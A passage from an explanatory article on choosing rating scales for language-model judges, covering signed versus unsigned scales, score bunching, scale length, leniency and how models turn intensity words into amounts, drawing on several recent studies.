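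Verbal labels can cancel the effect of a scale's numbers. In four of those experiments every level had a verbal label, and answers did not differ significantly between the signed and unsigned scales. Toepoel and Dillman (2008) tested this more directly in *Words, Numbers and Visual Heuristics in Web Surveys*. They compared a scale from -2 to 2 with one from 1 to 5 in a Dutch panel, with words either on every level or only at the two ends. According to the journal version of their paper, the numbers and colours at the ends affected answers only when the levels in between had no words.

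### Sixteen scales and five models

Jo and colleagues ran the corresponding test on language models, and varied two other features of the scale along with the sign. They used these ranges:

| Number of levels | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | -1 to +1 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | -2 to +2 | 1 to 5 |
| 11 | -5 to +5 | 0 to 10 |
| 21 | -10 to +10 | 0 to 20 |

Each range came in a whole-number version and a continuous version that allowed decimals, which makes 16 scales. (The number of levels of a continuous scale refers to its whole numbers.)

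The judges were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, all at their lowest reasoning setting. They rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Each judge worked once with a short prompt and once with a rubric, a detailed list of criteria to score separately before the final rating.

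The comparison uses minimal pairs, meaning two scales that differ in exactly one feature. There are 40 of them: 8 that differ in format (whole numbers or decimals), 24 in range and 8 in sign. For each pair of scales $s$ and $t$, Jo and colleagues computed how far the normalised score $z$ moved on average over the $N$ texts:

$$\text{mean shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |z_{i,s} - z_{i,t}|$$

They also divided the normalised scale into thirds (low, middle and high) and counted the texts that moved to a different third. The two measures can disagree, since a move from 0.30 to 0.36 crosses from low to middle, while a larger move from 0.70 to 0.95 stays within high.

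| Feature changed | Mean shift | Texts that change category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

These averages give equal weight to three tasks with very different results. Depending on which feature changed, 8% to 10% of the film reviews changed category, as did 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 29% to 40% of the comments rated for toxicity. The familiar summary that "a fifth of texts change category" is therefore inaccurate for all three tasks. Which feature changed made little difference for sentiment and political leaning, but the sign mattered most for toxicity.

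Changing the sign also had a larger effect on continuous scales, where it moved 24.4% of texts to another category, than on whole-number scales, where it moved 16.3%. The continuous prompts had labels only at the bottom, middle and top, while the whole-number prompts with five or more levels also had labels in between, such as "slightly toxic". Full labels may therefore reduce the effect of sign in models, as they do in people, but they clearly don't remove it. This comparison can't isolate the effect of labels, because the number format changed too.

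### Why toxicity ratings move so far

The judges put 12% to 22% of the comments in the high third of the continuous unsigned scales, compared with 47% to 52% on the continuous signed scales. This is why Jo and colleagues suspect that the judges treat 0 as "not toxic" wherever it falls on the scale.

A rude comment that a judge would rate 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 has a normalised score of 0.40, in the middle third. The equivalent rating on a scale from -5 to +5 is -1. But a judge that takes 0 to mean "not toxic" uses only the upper half of that scale. It would rate the same comment +2, which is four-tenths of the way from 0 to +5. That normalises to (2 + 5) / 10 = 0.70, in the high third, even though the judge's assessment of the comment is the same. A polite comment would get a 0 and normalise to 0.50, so the analysis would record it as moderately toxic.

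In general, a comment with the normalised score $u$ on the unsigned scale would get

$$z = \frac{1 + u}{2}$$

on the signed one. Every comment above one third on the unsigned scale then lands in the high third, and none at all lands in the low third. This gives a designer a quick check. If a signed scale for a unipolar construct produces hardly any ratings in its lowest third, and the sample includes plenty of harmless texts, the judge is probably misreading the zero.

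The judges in the study can't have misread the zero on every comment. The overall mean shift for sign is 0.085, averaged equally over three tasks, so the mean shift for toxicity is at most 0.255, even if scores on the other two tasks did not change. The formula above gives a shift of $(1-u)/2$ for each misread comment. For those shifts to average 0.255 or less, the mean unsigned score would have to be at least 0.49, which is unlikely when so few comments reached the high third. Some judges probably misread the zero some of the time.

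They did so even though the prompt told them to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity. Adding a sentence of explanation may therefore not be enough to make a signed scale work here.

Jo and colleagues point out that toxicity was the only unipolar construct in the study, so something else about the task could have made it more sensitive. Judging a comment's toxicity may be harder than judging whether a reviewer liked a film, for example. But difficulty alone would not obviously push ratings upwards on signed scales, whereas misreading zero would. Testing other unipolar constructs, such as urgency or confidence, would better distinguish between these explanations.

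The human labels are a poor standard for severity, because they record the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, and everybody can agree that a comment is mildly toxic. By these labels, 43% of the comments fall in the high third, which is much closer to the signed scales, but this is weak evidence that the signed scales were right.

### How much of the change is rounding

A whole-number scale forces a judge to round, as the first section showed with a single film review. The effect on a whole set of ratings is easy to estimate. On a scale with $k$ levels, neighbouring levels are $1/(k-1)$ apart after normalisation. A score is at most half that distance from the nearest level, and if the scores are spread evenly, the average distance is half of that again:

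$$\text{mean shift from rounding} = \frac{1}{4(k-1)}$$

Rounding can also change a score's category. A continuous score of 0.30 is in the low third, but the nearest level on a three-level scale is 0.50, in the middle third. Rounding moves every score between 0.25 and 0.33 from the low third to the middle, and every score between 0.67 and 0.75 from the high third to the middle. If scores are evenly spread, this affects a sixth of them. The table compares these estimates with what Jo and colleagues observed when they changed only the format.

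| | 3 levels | 21 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift from rounding alone | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| Mean shift observed | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| Category changes from rounding alone | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Category changes observed | 18% to 20% | 18% to 20% |

So on three levels, rounding could produce most of the observed change even if the judge's opinions were perfectly stable. On 21 levels, rounding would move the scores by only 0.025 even if every score lay exactly halfway between two levels, which leaves at least 0.053 of the change unexplained.

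The estimate for three levels is rough because the scores were not evenly spread. The judges rated most film reviews near the ends of the scale and many news sentences near the middle, and they favoured whole numbers even where decimals were allowed. Rounding to three levels doesn't change a score that is already on one of them, but it changes a score of 0.25 or 0.75 by 0.25.

Rounding also inflates the measured effect of changing the range. Changing the range moved scores by 0.128 on whole-number scales and by 0.068 on continuous ones, where the judge doesn't have to round. It also changed the category of 21.5% of texts on whole-number scales and 14.9% on continuous ones. The continuous figures better show how a judge reacts to the range itself.

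Of the three comparisons, the one between signed and unsigned scales is the least confounded by rounding. A signed scale and its unsigned counterpart have the same number of levels, so an ideal judge would round identically on both.

### Other changes hidden in the pairs

Some of the minimal pairs differ in more than the feature they are supposed to isolate. On the whole-number scales for sentiment, the anchors change with the range. The top level is "positive" on three levels, "very positive" on five and "extremely positive" on eleven. If a review is positive but not very positive, a judge that follows the anchors will give it the top level out of three, for a normalised score of 1, but the fourth level out of five, for 0.75. A judge can therefore apply both scales correctly and still produce a large shift in score.

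The format pairs have a similar problem on scales with five or more levels, because the whole-number version includes anchors that the continuous version lacks. This may account for some of the unexplained shift on scales with 21 levels.

The short unsigned scales start at 1 and the long ones at 0, so 8 of the 24 range pairs also change the starting number. Jo and colleagues say they chose these ranges so that every scale would have an exact midpoint, but 0–2 and 0–4 would have had one too. The starting number matters most for toxicity, where 0 is a natural way to write "none" and 1 could suggest a trace. There is some evidence that the starting number affects people's answers. Bottoni and Aizpurua describe a Pew Research Center experiment in which fewer people chose the midpoint and answers moved towards the low end when a left-right scale was renumbered from 0–6 to 1–7.

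More seriously, the study reports no comparison of identical runs. The three open models ran at temperature 1.0, which makes random variation likely, and the two commercial models ran at their providers' default settings. Some of the texts that changed category would surely have done so even if the scale had stayed the same. The confidence intervals are very narrow, but they only describe how the results would vary with a different sample of texts, not how they would vary if the same texts were run again.

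Random variation could explain many of the changes in sentiment and political leaning. If most of those changes were random, format, range and sign should have similar effects, which is what the study found. For sentiment, at most 10% of the reviews changed in total, so noise can account for no more than that. The toxicity result is much less likely to be noise, because random variation might move many comments between categories but would not more than double the share in the high third whenever the scale is signed.

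### What rubrics and reasoning changed

Jo and colleagues expected rubrics to help if the instability came from vague criteria. Rubrics should make no difference if it came from turning a judgement into a number. With rubrics, both measures stayed within 0.007 of their values under the short prompt, whichever feature changed. This supports the second explanation, though rubrics might also have failed to reduce random variation between runs.

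The one visible effect of the rubrics was to lower agreement with the human labels for political leaning, from 0.56 to 0.51 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to each category. Those labels describe the news outlet, not the sentence, so the drop may not mean much.

Higher reasoning settings helped slightly, but they produced a lot of extra text and left most of the problem in place. For the three open models, going from the lowest to the highest setting reduced the mean shift by 0.016 for sign, 0.009 for format and 0.006 for range. It reduced the share of texts that changed category by 2.6 percentage points for sign and 1.1 for format, with no clear change for range. With Qwen3.8 27B, the share for range rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

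Switching to a different model doesn't solve the problem either. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was the least sensitive of the five models and Qwen3.8 27B the most, but the choice of model explained only 1.3% of the variation in how many texts changed category. The task explained 58.9%, and combinations of task and scale, such as a signed scale for toxicity, explained another 16.0%. All five models are small or inexpensive, so larger ones might behave differently.

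### Matching the sign to the quality

Jo and colleagues arrive at much the same rule as the survey researchers. A unipolar construct should have an unsigned scale, where the lowest level means the quality is absent. A bipolar construct can have a signed scale, where 0 means neutral.

| Quality | Suitable scale | Meaning of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0 to 10 | No toxicity |
| Sentiment | -5 to +5, or 0 to 10 | Neutral on the signed scale, most negative on the unsigned one |
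| Political leaning | -5 to +5, or 0 to 10 | Centre on the signed scale, furthest left on the unsigned one |

The evidence for the first half of the rule is fairly good. The shift in the toxicity ratings is large, it goes in the direction the proposed mechanism predicts, and people reinterpret signed scales in a related way. An unsigned scale takes no extra effort, so there is little reason to risk using a signed one. Starting the scale at 0 instead of 1 seems sensible, but the study can't show that this helps.

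The case for using signed scales to rate sentiment and political leaning rests mostly on the argument that the numbers should suggest the right meaning. Jo and colleagues found that switching between signed and unsigned scales changed fewer ratings of these qualities than of toxicity, but they did not find that signed scales gave better ratings. An unsigned scale with a labelled midpoint is also a reasonable choice for these qualities. Sangster and colleagues even prefer one when few answers are likely to be negative, because half of a signed scale would then be almost unused.

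Some qualities can be rated on either a signed or an unsigned scale. A judge might rate advice on a signed scale from harmful to helpful, or on an unsigned scale of helpfulness, where useless and dangerous advice both belong at the bottom. The designer has to decide which question to ask before choosing the numbers. If one text can be both helpful and harmful, two unsigned scales will record this better than a single signed scale, which cannot show both. Sangster and colleagues suggest the same for happiness and sadness.

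Suitable human ratings can help a designer choose between scales, but rank correlation is unsuitable for detecting a misread zero. The formula $z = (1+u)/2$ keeps all the texts in order, so the correlation would stay the same even though nearly every comment outside the high third moved up a category. Across all 16 scales, the rank correlation with human labels stayed between 0.87 and 0.95 for sentiment and between 0.24 and 0.38 for toxicity. A designer who plans to use a cut-off should compare the share of texts above it on each scale and read some of the texts that cross it.

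## Choosing how many levels the scale has

A scale with more levels lets a judge record finer differences. On a five-level scale, a judge that finds one summary slightly better than another may have to give both a 4, while on a scale from 0 to 100 it could give them 83 and 78. The extra levels help only if the judge uses them and the small differences it records are real. Language models tend to put most of their ratings on a few values of a long scale, a pattern known as bunching.

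### Bunching on a scale from 0 to 100

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The table gives averages over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Most frequent value | Share of answers with that value | Share with the top three values | Different values used |
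|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

Accuracy alone does not explain these high values. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct on only 79% of the questions where it gave 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those where it gave 95.

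When confidence scores bunch at a few values, a small change to a cut-off can greatly change how many answers are sent for review. Suppose an operator uses GPT-5.2 and sends a human every answer with a confidence below 95. Changing the rule to "95 or below" would send the human another 42% of all answers. Moving the cut-off from 91 to 94 would probably change almost nothing.

Dai and Wang attribute the bunching to how common round numbers are in training text. They found that multiples of five held over 90% of the probability among the leading candidate tokens in the two open models they examined. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The probability-weighted mean from the first section could still distinguish between two answers that both get a 95, since they can differ in how much probability the model put on 90.

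(The study also reports entropies, which measure how widely the answers spread, but they are too low to fit the shares in the table. Gemini's shares imply at least 1.3 bits, and the study gives 0.95.)

Bunching also occurs in ratings other than confidence. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) cites work by Licht and collaborators that found it when models rated political texts.

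### What the unused levels are worth

Suppose a judge rates 100 texts on a 100-point scale but uses only five values.

| Rating out of 100 | Number of texts | Equivalent level out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 2 |
| 85 | 15 | 3 |
| 90 | 30 | 4 |
| 95 | 40 | 5 |

Replacing each rating with the level in the last column keeps the texts in the same order with the same ties, so five levels distinguish the texts as well as the 100-point scale does. Only the spacing is lost, which is 10 points between the lowest two values and 5 between the others. That spacing is worth keeping only if it reflects real differences in quality.

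This judge actually does worse than five levels could, because it uses them unevenly. If $p_i$ is the share of texts at value $i$, the chance that two randomly chosen texts get different ratings is roughly

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

which is 0.715 here and would be 0.80 if each value had 20 texts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares in the earlier table put the figure at about 0.50 at most. A yes-or-no scale would do as well if the model used both answers equally often.

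A prompt with five levels might not work as well for the judge in the example. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge might use only 3, 4 and 5 and so make fewer distinctions than it did on the long scale, which is why the designer has to test the shorter one.

### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Dai and Wang compared five scales, from 0–5 to 0–100, using a measure from psychology called meta-d′. It shows how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They first chose a cut-off and counted every answer above it as high-confidence. If $H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence and $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

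$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that is highly confident on 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones has a meta-d′ of about 1. A model that is equally confident whether it is right or wrong has a meta-d′ of 0, however high its confidence.

They also divided meta-d′ by d′ to allow for the difficulty of the questions. The result is the M-ratio, and a value of 1 is supposed to mean that the confidence ratings capture all the information available to the model about its own accuracy. Normally d′ measures performance on the task itself, but Dai and Wang's formula computes it, like meta-d′, from the confidence ratings, which makes the ratio hard to interpret. The table shows both measures, averaged over the six models and Llama-3-8B.

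| Scale | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale ranked first for all seven models. Its gain over the 0–100 scale was small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average M-ratio overlap (0.78 to 0.86 for 0–20 and 0.72 to 0.80 for 0–100). However, the difference was statistically significant within each model, ranging from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B. It stayed the same for the two models that Dai and Wang also ran at higher temperatures.

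The cut-offs are a bigger worry than the overlap. Dai and Wang used 0.9 and 0.95 on the normalised scale. With the 0.9 cut-off, the high-confidence answers are 91 to 100 on the longest scale and 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, but only the top level on 0–10 and 0–5. A model with 90% confidence would count as low-confidence if it answered 90 out of 100, but as high-confidence if it rounded up to 5 out of 5. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from where the cut-off falls. Dai and Wang leave an analysis over all possible cut-offs to future work.

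They also report that the 0–20 scale improved calibration. The usual measure of calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. GPT-5.2's error on the general-knowledge questions fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers. The results for Llama 4 Maverick were similar. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from how bunched ratings fall into bins.

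A designer who needs stated confidence can still reasonably use a 0–20 scale. It takes no extra work, all seven models did slightly better with it, and 21 levels are enough to keep rounding errors small.

### Shifted and irregular ranges

Removing the bottom of the scale to prevent bunching near the top can lower a model's M-ratio. Dai and Wang kept the maximum at 100 and tried minimums of 20, 40 and 60, telling the model each time that the minimum meant no confidence. A minimum of 20 made no significant difference. With a minimum of 60, the M-ratio fell for every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B.

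The models didn't spread their answers over the new range. A 95 normalises to 0.95 on the usual scale but to (95 - 60) / 40 = 0.875 on the shortened one, so a model's confidence score falls even if it keeps writing 95. The lower score is also below both cut-offs, which probably exaggerates the fall in the M-ratio.

Irregular ranges, such as 0–73 and 14–86, reduced the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. Multiples of five still made up 68% to 83% of the answers, compared with 89% to 97% on the 0–100 scale, and the M-ratio fell for every model. With a range of 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the answers fell clearly outside the range, depending on the model. Even lowering the maximum from 100 to 97 reduced the M-ratio by 0.02 for every model. There seems to be no reason to use an irregular range in practice.

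### Agreement with human ratings

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked which scale makes models agree best with people. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items included summaries, answers to questions, moral decisions, possibly toxic texts and pairs of sentences to compare for similarity. The students usually waited about a week before rating the same benchmark on another scale. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old.

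The researchers averaged the students' ratings of each item, averaged the models' ratings, and compared the two using the intraclass correlation (ICC). In terms of variances, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The three terms are the variance between items, the variance due to one rater being more generous than another, and the remaining variance, or error. If people rate five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a model rates them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1. The variances are 2.5 for items, 0.5 for raters and 0 for error, so the ICC is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.83.

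| Scale | ICC, people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale | ICC among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 |

The ICC for the 0–5 scale is only 0.013 higher than for the 0–100 scale. With 150 items, each ICC is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because every scale used the same items. Random variation between runs could also affect the results. In a separate check, Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at a temperature of 1.

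The best scale also depended on the task. The 0–5 scale came first on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–10 did best on MT-Bench and 0–100 on sentence similarity. The 0–5 scale did best for three models, tied for first on Llama, and came second to 0–100 on Gemini and Mistral.

Li and colleagues did not test why 0–5 came out best overall. They suggest that the range of numbers changes how raters calibrate their scores, which seems to be true of people as well as models. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six female students hardly changed. The poor result for 0–10 may partly reflect a few people using that scale differently, which would be a weak reason to avoid it.

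The ICC also differs widely between tasks, which the overall figure doesn't show. On MT-Bench with the 0–5 scale, the ICC was only 0.517, yet the average gap between human and model ratings was 0.085, the smallest of the six benchmarks. The ICC can be low even with small gaps when the items differ so little in quality that the gaps are large by comparison. Pooling very different items increases the variation between items, which raises the ICC.

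### Why the two results can both be right

The 0–5 scale did worst in Dai and Wang's study and best in Li and colleagues' study. These results need not conflict, because the studies used different measures. Meta-d′ measures how well a model's confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones, while the ICC measures how closely its ratings match people's. People may make only a few real distinctions when they rate, so a short scale can be enough to match their ratings, but detecting small differences in confidence takes more levels.

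The two studies also used the 0–5 scale differently. Dai and Wang allowed only whole numbers, which gives six levels. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a 0–5 scale with one decimal place has 51 levels. The study by Li and colleagues compares ranges of numbers and cannot show how many levels are best. Jo and colleagues also found that ratings change with the range.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

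Bunching can also leave the end levels almost empty. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a screening task for cognitive impairment, in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. The scale runs from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose 597 drawings, about 100 for each score that human raters had given, so ratings that matched the human scores would be spread about evenly across the scale. Four models rated the drawings at temperature 0, with every level described in the prompt.

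GPT-5 had the smallest average error of the four models, 0.67 levels, and was within one level of the human score for 92% of the drawings. But of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, it gave only 34 a 0 and gave 57 a 1. Of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5, it gave 22 a 5 and 60 a 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet gave these drawings the lowest and highest scores even less often.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these errors as reluctance to give extreme scores. This fits the low end well, because GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 2 of the drawings that deserved a 1. It could evidently recognise a 0, but its threshold for giving one was too high. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to slightly fewer that deserved a 5. This looks more like an inability to tell the two levels apart, which encouraging the model to use the whole scale would not fix.

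Adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt, five for each level, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings with a true score of 5, but only from 35% to 41% on drawings with a true score of 0. Removing the medical language from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, increased the average error to 0.82.

Scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 does not change the screening result, because the study counts a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. These errors would matter if a doctor used the score to grade severity or follow a patient over time.

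Scores near the middle of the scale can also be the right response to weak evidence. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the overall performance, from 0 to 100, of online workers who had transcribed ten pages of hard-to-read images. For each worker, the model saw the result on one random page, along with the average and spread for all workers. It gave about 73 to a worker with a perfect page and 20 to one with no correct answers. These ratings were close to the best statistical prediction, because one page is weak evidence of performance on the other nine. They were also about 9 points more accurate on average than ratings by humans with the same information, or 13 points when the rating affected the worker's pay.

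### Leniency and severity

Ratings can also lean towards one end of the scale. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of chief executives of S&P 500 companies. One prompt used ordinary anchors from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". Another defined each level as a fifth of the group, so that a 1 meant the worst 20%.

| Rating | Ordinary anchors | Levels defined as fifths |
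|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 13.5% |

This pattern isn't necessarily wrong with ordinary anchors, since most people who run large companies may well meet expectations, but it must be wrong when the levels are fifths, because 20% of the group belongs at each level. The model put only one chief executive in the bottom fifth. When it rated the chief executives in random groups of five, it put about four of them (0.8%) there, and the average rating went up.

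Rating in groups worked much better for job applications. The researchers had GPT-5-mini write applications at five levels of quality and then rate them in separate prompts. When it rated them one at a time with ordinary anchors, its scores were too high on average. When it rated them in groups of five, with the levels defined as fifths, it placed about 20% of the applications at each level. On that scale, the average distance from the intended level was 0.68 when it rated applications singly and 0.53 when it rated them in groups of five. Rating in groups of three on the same scale was barely more accurate than rating singly.

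An application's text shows its quality, while the prompt about chief executives gave only a name and a company, which probably explains much of the difference. The result for online workers supports this explanation. The model had a performance figure for each worker and information about how the others had done, and it placed 22% of them in the bottom fifth even when rating them one at a time. However, the applications are an easy test because the same model wrote and rated them.

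Models can also be too harsh. Hong and colleagues, who work for the text-analysis company Dimension Labs, had three GPT models read the comments of 9,961 baseball fans and predict each fan's rating of the game experience from 0 to 10. On average, the predictions were 0.83 points too low with the best combination of prompt and model (GPT-4.1 with a customised prompt) and 1.18 points too low with the worst (GPT-4.1-mini). GPT-5.2 did no better on average than the older GPT-4.1.

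With the best combination, the model was off by an average of 0.42 points for fans who gave a 10, but by about 2 points for those who gave a 6 or a 0. It did not generally avoid the top of the scale, and matched 68% of the 10s exactly.

Adding levels to the scale would not supply information that is missing from a comment. One fan wrote that the game was exciting, then complained about a vendor, and gave the day an 8. The model predicted 4. Comments often dwell on queues or parking even when the fan enjoyed the day, and the text does not show how much these things mattered to the writer. A customised prompt that instructed the model not to penalise minor complaints too heavily reduced the average shortfall in predicted ratings from 0.96 to 0.83, but it did not supply the missing information.

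The direction of the error depends on what the judge is rating and how much evidence it has, so no fixed correction, such as subtracting half a point, would suit every judge.

### Matching the scale to the purpose

These are reasonable starting points.

| Purpose | Scale |
|---|---|
| Sorting texts into groups that get different treatment | One level for each treatment, with an anchor on every level |
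| Matching existing human ratings | The scale the people used |
| Rating quality when no human scale exists | 0 to 5, perhaps with decimals |
| Stating confidence in an answer | 0 to 20 |
| Picking the best of several answers | A longer scale or a probability-weighted mean, to avoid ties |

The evidence for the confidence scale is modest, and the evidence for 0–5 is weaker. The other recommendations follow mainly from what each use requires. For example, if an operator will only accept, reject or review a text, a 100-point scale adds nothing except the need to choose two cut-offs.

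Before choosing a scale, a designer should have the model rate about a hundred varied texts on each candidate scale and count how many texts get each value. If two scales produce about the same number of ties, the shorter one is easier to anchor and check. If the longer scale separates more texts, some of the extra differences may be noise, so the designer should check that they appear again in a second run.

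When most ratings fall on one or two levels, the obvious thing to try is clearer anchors that describe what separates those levels, for example which fault lowers a 5 to a 4. Scored examples can also help, as they did at the top of the clock scale, but they lengthen every prompt and may not help equally at both ends of the scale.

Rating texts jointly, in groups, is worth trying when the texts themselves contain enough evidence to compare them. A text's rating may then depend on the others in its group, so the designer should form the groups at random and shuffle them between runs. A judge that only ranks each group of five from worst to best will always put one text at the bottom, although about a third of random groups contain nothing from the bottom fifth ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Joint rating is therefore a poor choice for a fixed pass mark, where a text should pass or fail on its own merits.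 Comparing texts in pairs is a related remedy with its own drawbacks.

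## Stating intensity in an instruction

A model given an instruction such as "slightly increase the innovation budget" has to turn "slightly" into an amount. Stronger words should produce larger changes, even words close in strength should produce different changes, and each word should have a similar effect in every situation.

### Ten words, five amounts

Tabach tested all three on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, using the ten intensity words from the first section. The model had to divide a role's time between three tasks by passing numbers to a software tool, and the shares had to add up to 100%. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at 0.7, for a total of 6,620 runs including a few control prompts.

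The simplest prompt is a request for "slightly" or "drastically" more time on innovation and omits the current share. The table gives the median share of time at temperature 0.

| Words | Intended strength | Median share |
|---|---|---|
| slightly, marginally | 1 | 0.50 |
| somewhat, mildly | 2 | 0.50 |
| moderately | 3 | 0.45 |
| considerably, substantially | 4 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| significantly | 5 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
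| drastically, dramatically | 6 | 0.70 |

The ten words produced only five different medians. The four weakest words gave exactly 0.50 in every run, and "moderately" gave less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may take "moderately" as a call for restraint, as in "keep it moderate".

The rank correlation between intended strength and Haiku's answer is still 0.845, but a model could score this high by separating the words into only two groups. If it answered 0.50 to the five weaker words and 0.70 to the five stronger ones, its rank correlation on the same scale would be 0.88, even though it would give "considerably" and "drastically" the same answer.

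Most of a rank correlation comes from words that are far apart in strength. Tabach's ten words form 41 pairs with different intended strengths, and 25 of these combine a word from the weaker half with one from the stronger half. Haiku ordered all 25 correctly. Another eight pairs fall within the weaker half, and Haiku ordered none of them correctly: it tied four and reversed four. So stronger words broadly produce larger numbers, but a designer who needs "slightly" and "somewhat" to differ has to compare those two words directly.

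Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 doesn't restore the lost distinctions. It gave six medians instead of five, and a rank correlation of 0.834.

The prompt partly explains these results. "More time" has no clear meaning without a starting value, so 0.50 could be a small increase or a large one. Tabach also did not test a prompt without an intensity word, so 0.50 may be Haiku's answer to any request for more innovation.

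The order of the words is uncertain too. Tabach based it loosely on a standard English grammar by Quirk and colleagues, but only three of the ten words appear in that book's lists, and no human raters have checked the order. People might not distinguish "slightly" from "marginally" either. The experiment also covers only one model and one task, and it tests only requests for an increase.

### The same word from a different starting point

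A second prompt removes the ambiguity by stating the current share, for example "The current innovation allocation is 25%", before asking for the increase. Tabach used ten starting values from 0% to 89%. At starting values up to 10%, the rank correlation between strength and answer rose above 0.91, so much of the inconsistency in the first test probably came from the missing starting value.

At higher starting shares, the words again had similar effects. When the starting share was 0% or 5%, the five stronger words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than the five weaker words did. At 50% the gap was 5 points. At 75% there was no gap, and all ten words had a median of 80%.

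Tabach reports that, in two separate tests, the starting value explains 78% of the variation in the ranked answers and the word only 8%. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the answer is the share after the increase, not the size of the increase. Even a model that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "substantially" would give higher answers when the starting value was higher. The shrinking gap is better evidence, since it concerns the size of the change.

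The gap between the words shrinks partly because a higher starting value leaves less room for an increase. From 75%, for example, the increase cannot exceed 25 points. If each word raised the value by its own fixed fraction of the remaining room, the 40-point gap at a starting value of 0% would fall to 20 points at 50% and 10 points at 75%. The observed gaps were only 5 and 0 points, so the words stopped having different effects while there was still room for a difference.

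At 89%, Haiku produced text instead of using the tool in 121 of 300 runs at temperature 0, usually a note that the shares must add up to 100%.

| Word | Runs without action, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The five weaker words | 0 each |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 30 each |
| dramatically | 29 |
| drastically | 2 |

The weaker words produced small increases under the same rule, so the stated reason can't explain why the model declined. Tabach thinks that a strong word implies a large change, and that the model declines when a large change is impossible. "Drastically" may work because it can mean "as much as possible". "Drastically" and "dramatically" gave the same result in the first test but nearly opposite results in this one. Software that waits for the model to act should therefore check whether it did, and ask the user for a specific amount if it didn't.

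### Trading points against stated pain and pleasure

Sometimes the model has to choose between options, and a stronger word can only shift the choice toward one of them. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simple game. The nine models it tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later studies reuse the design.

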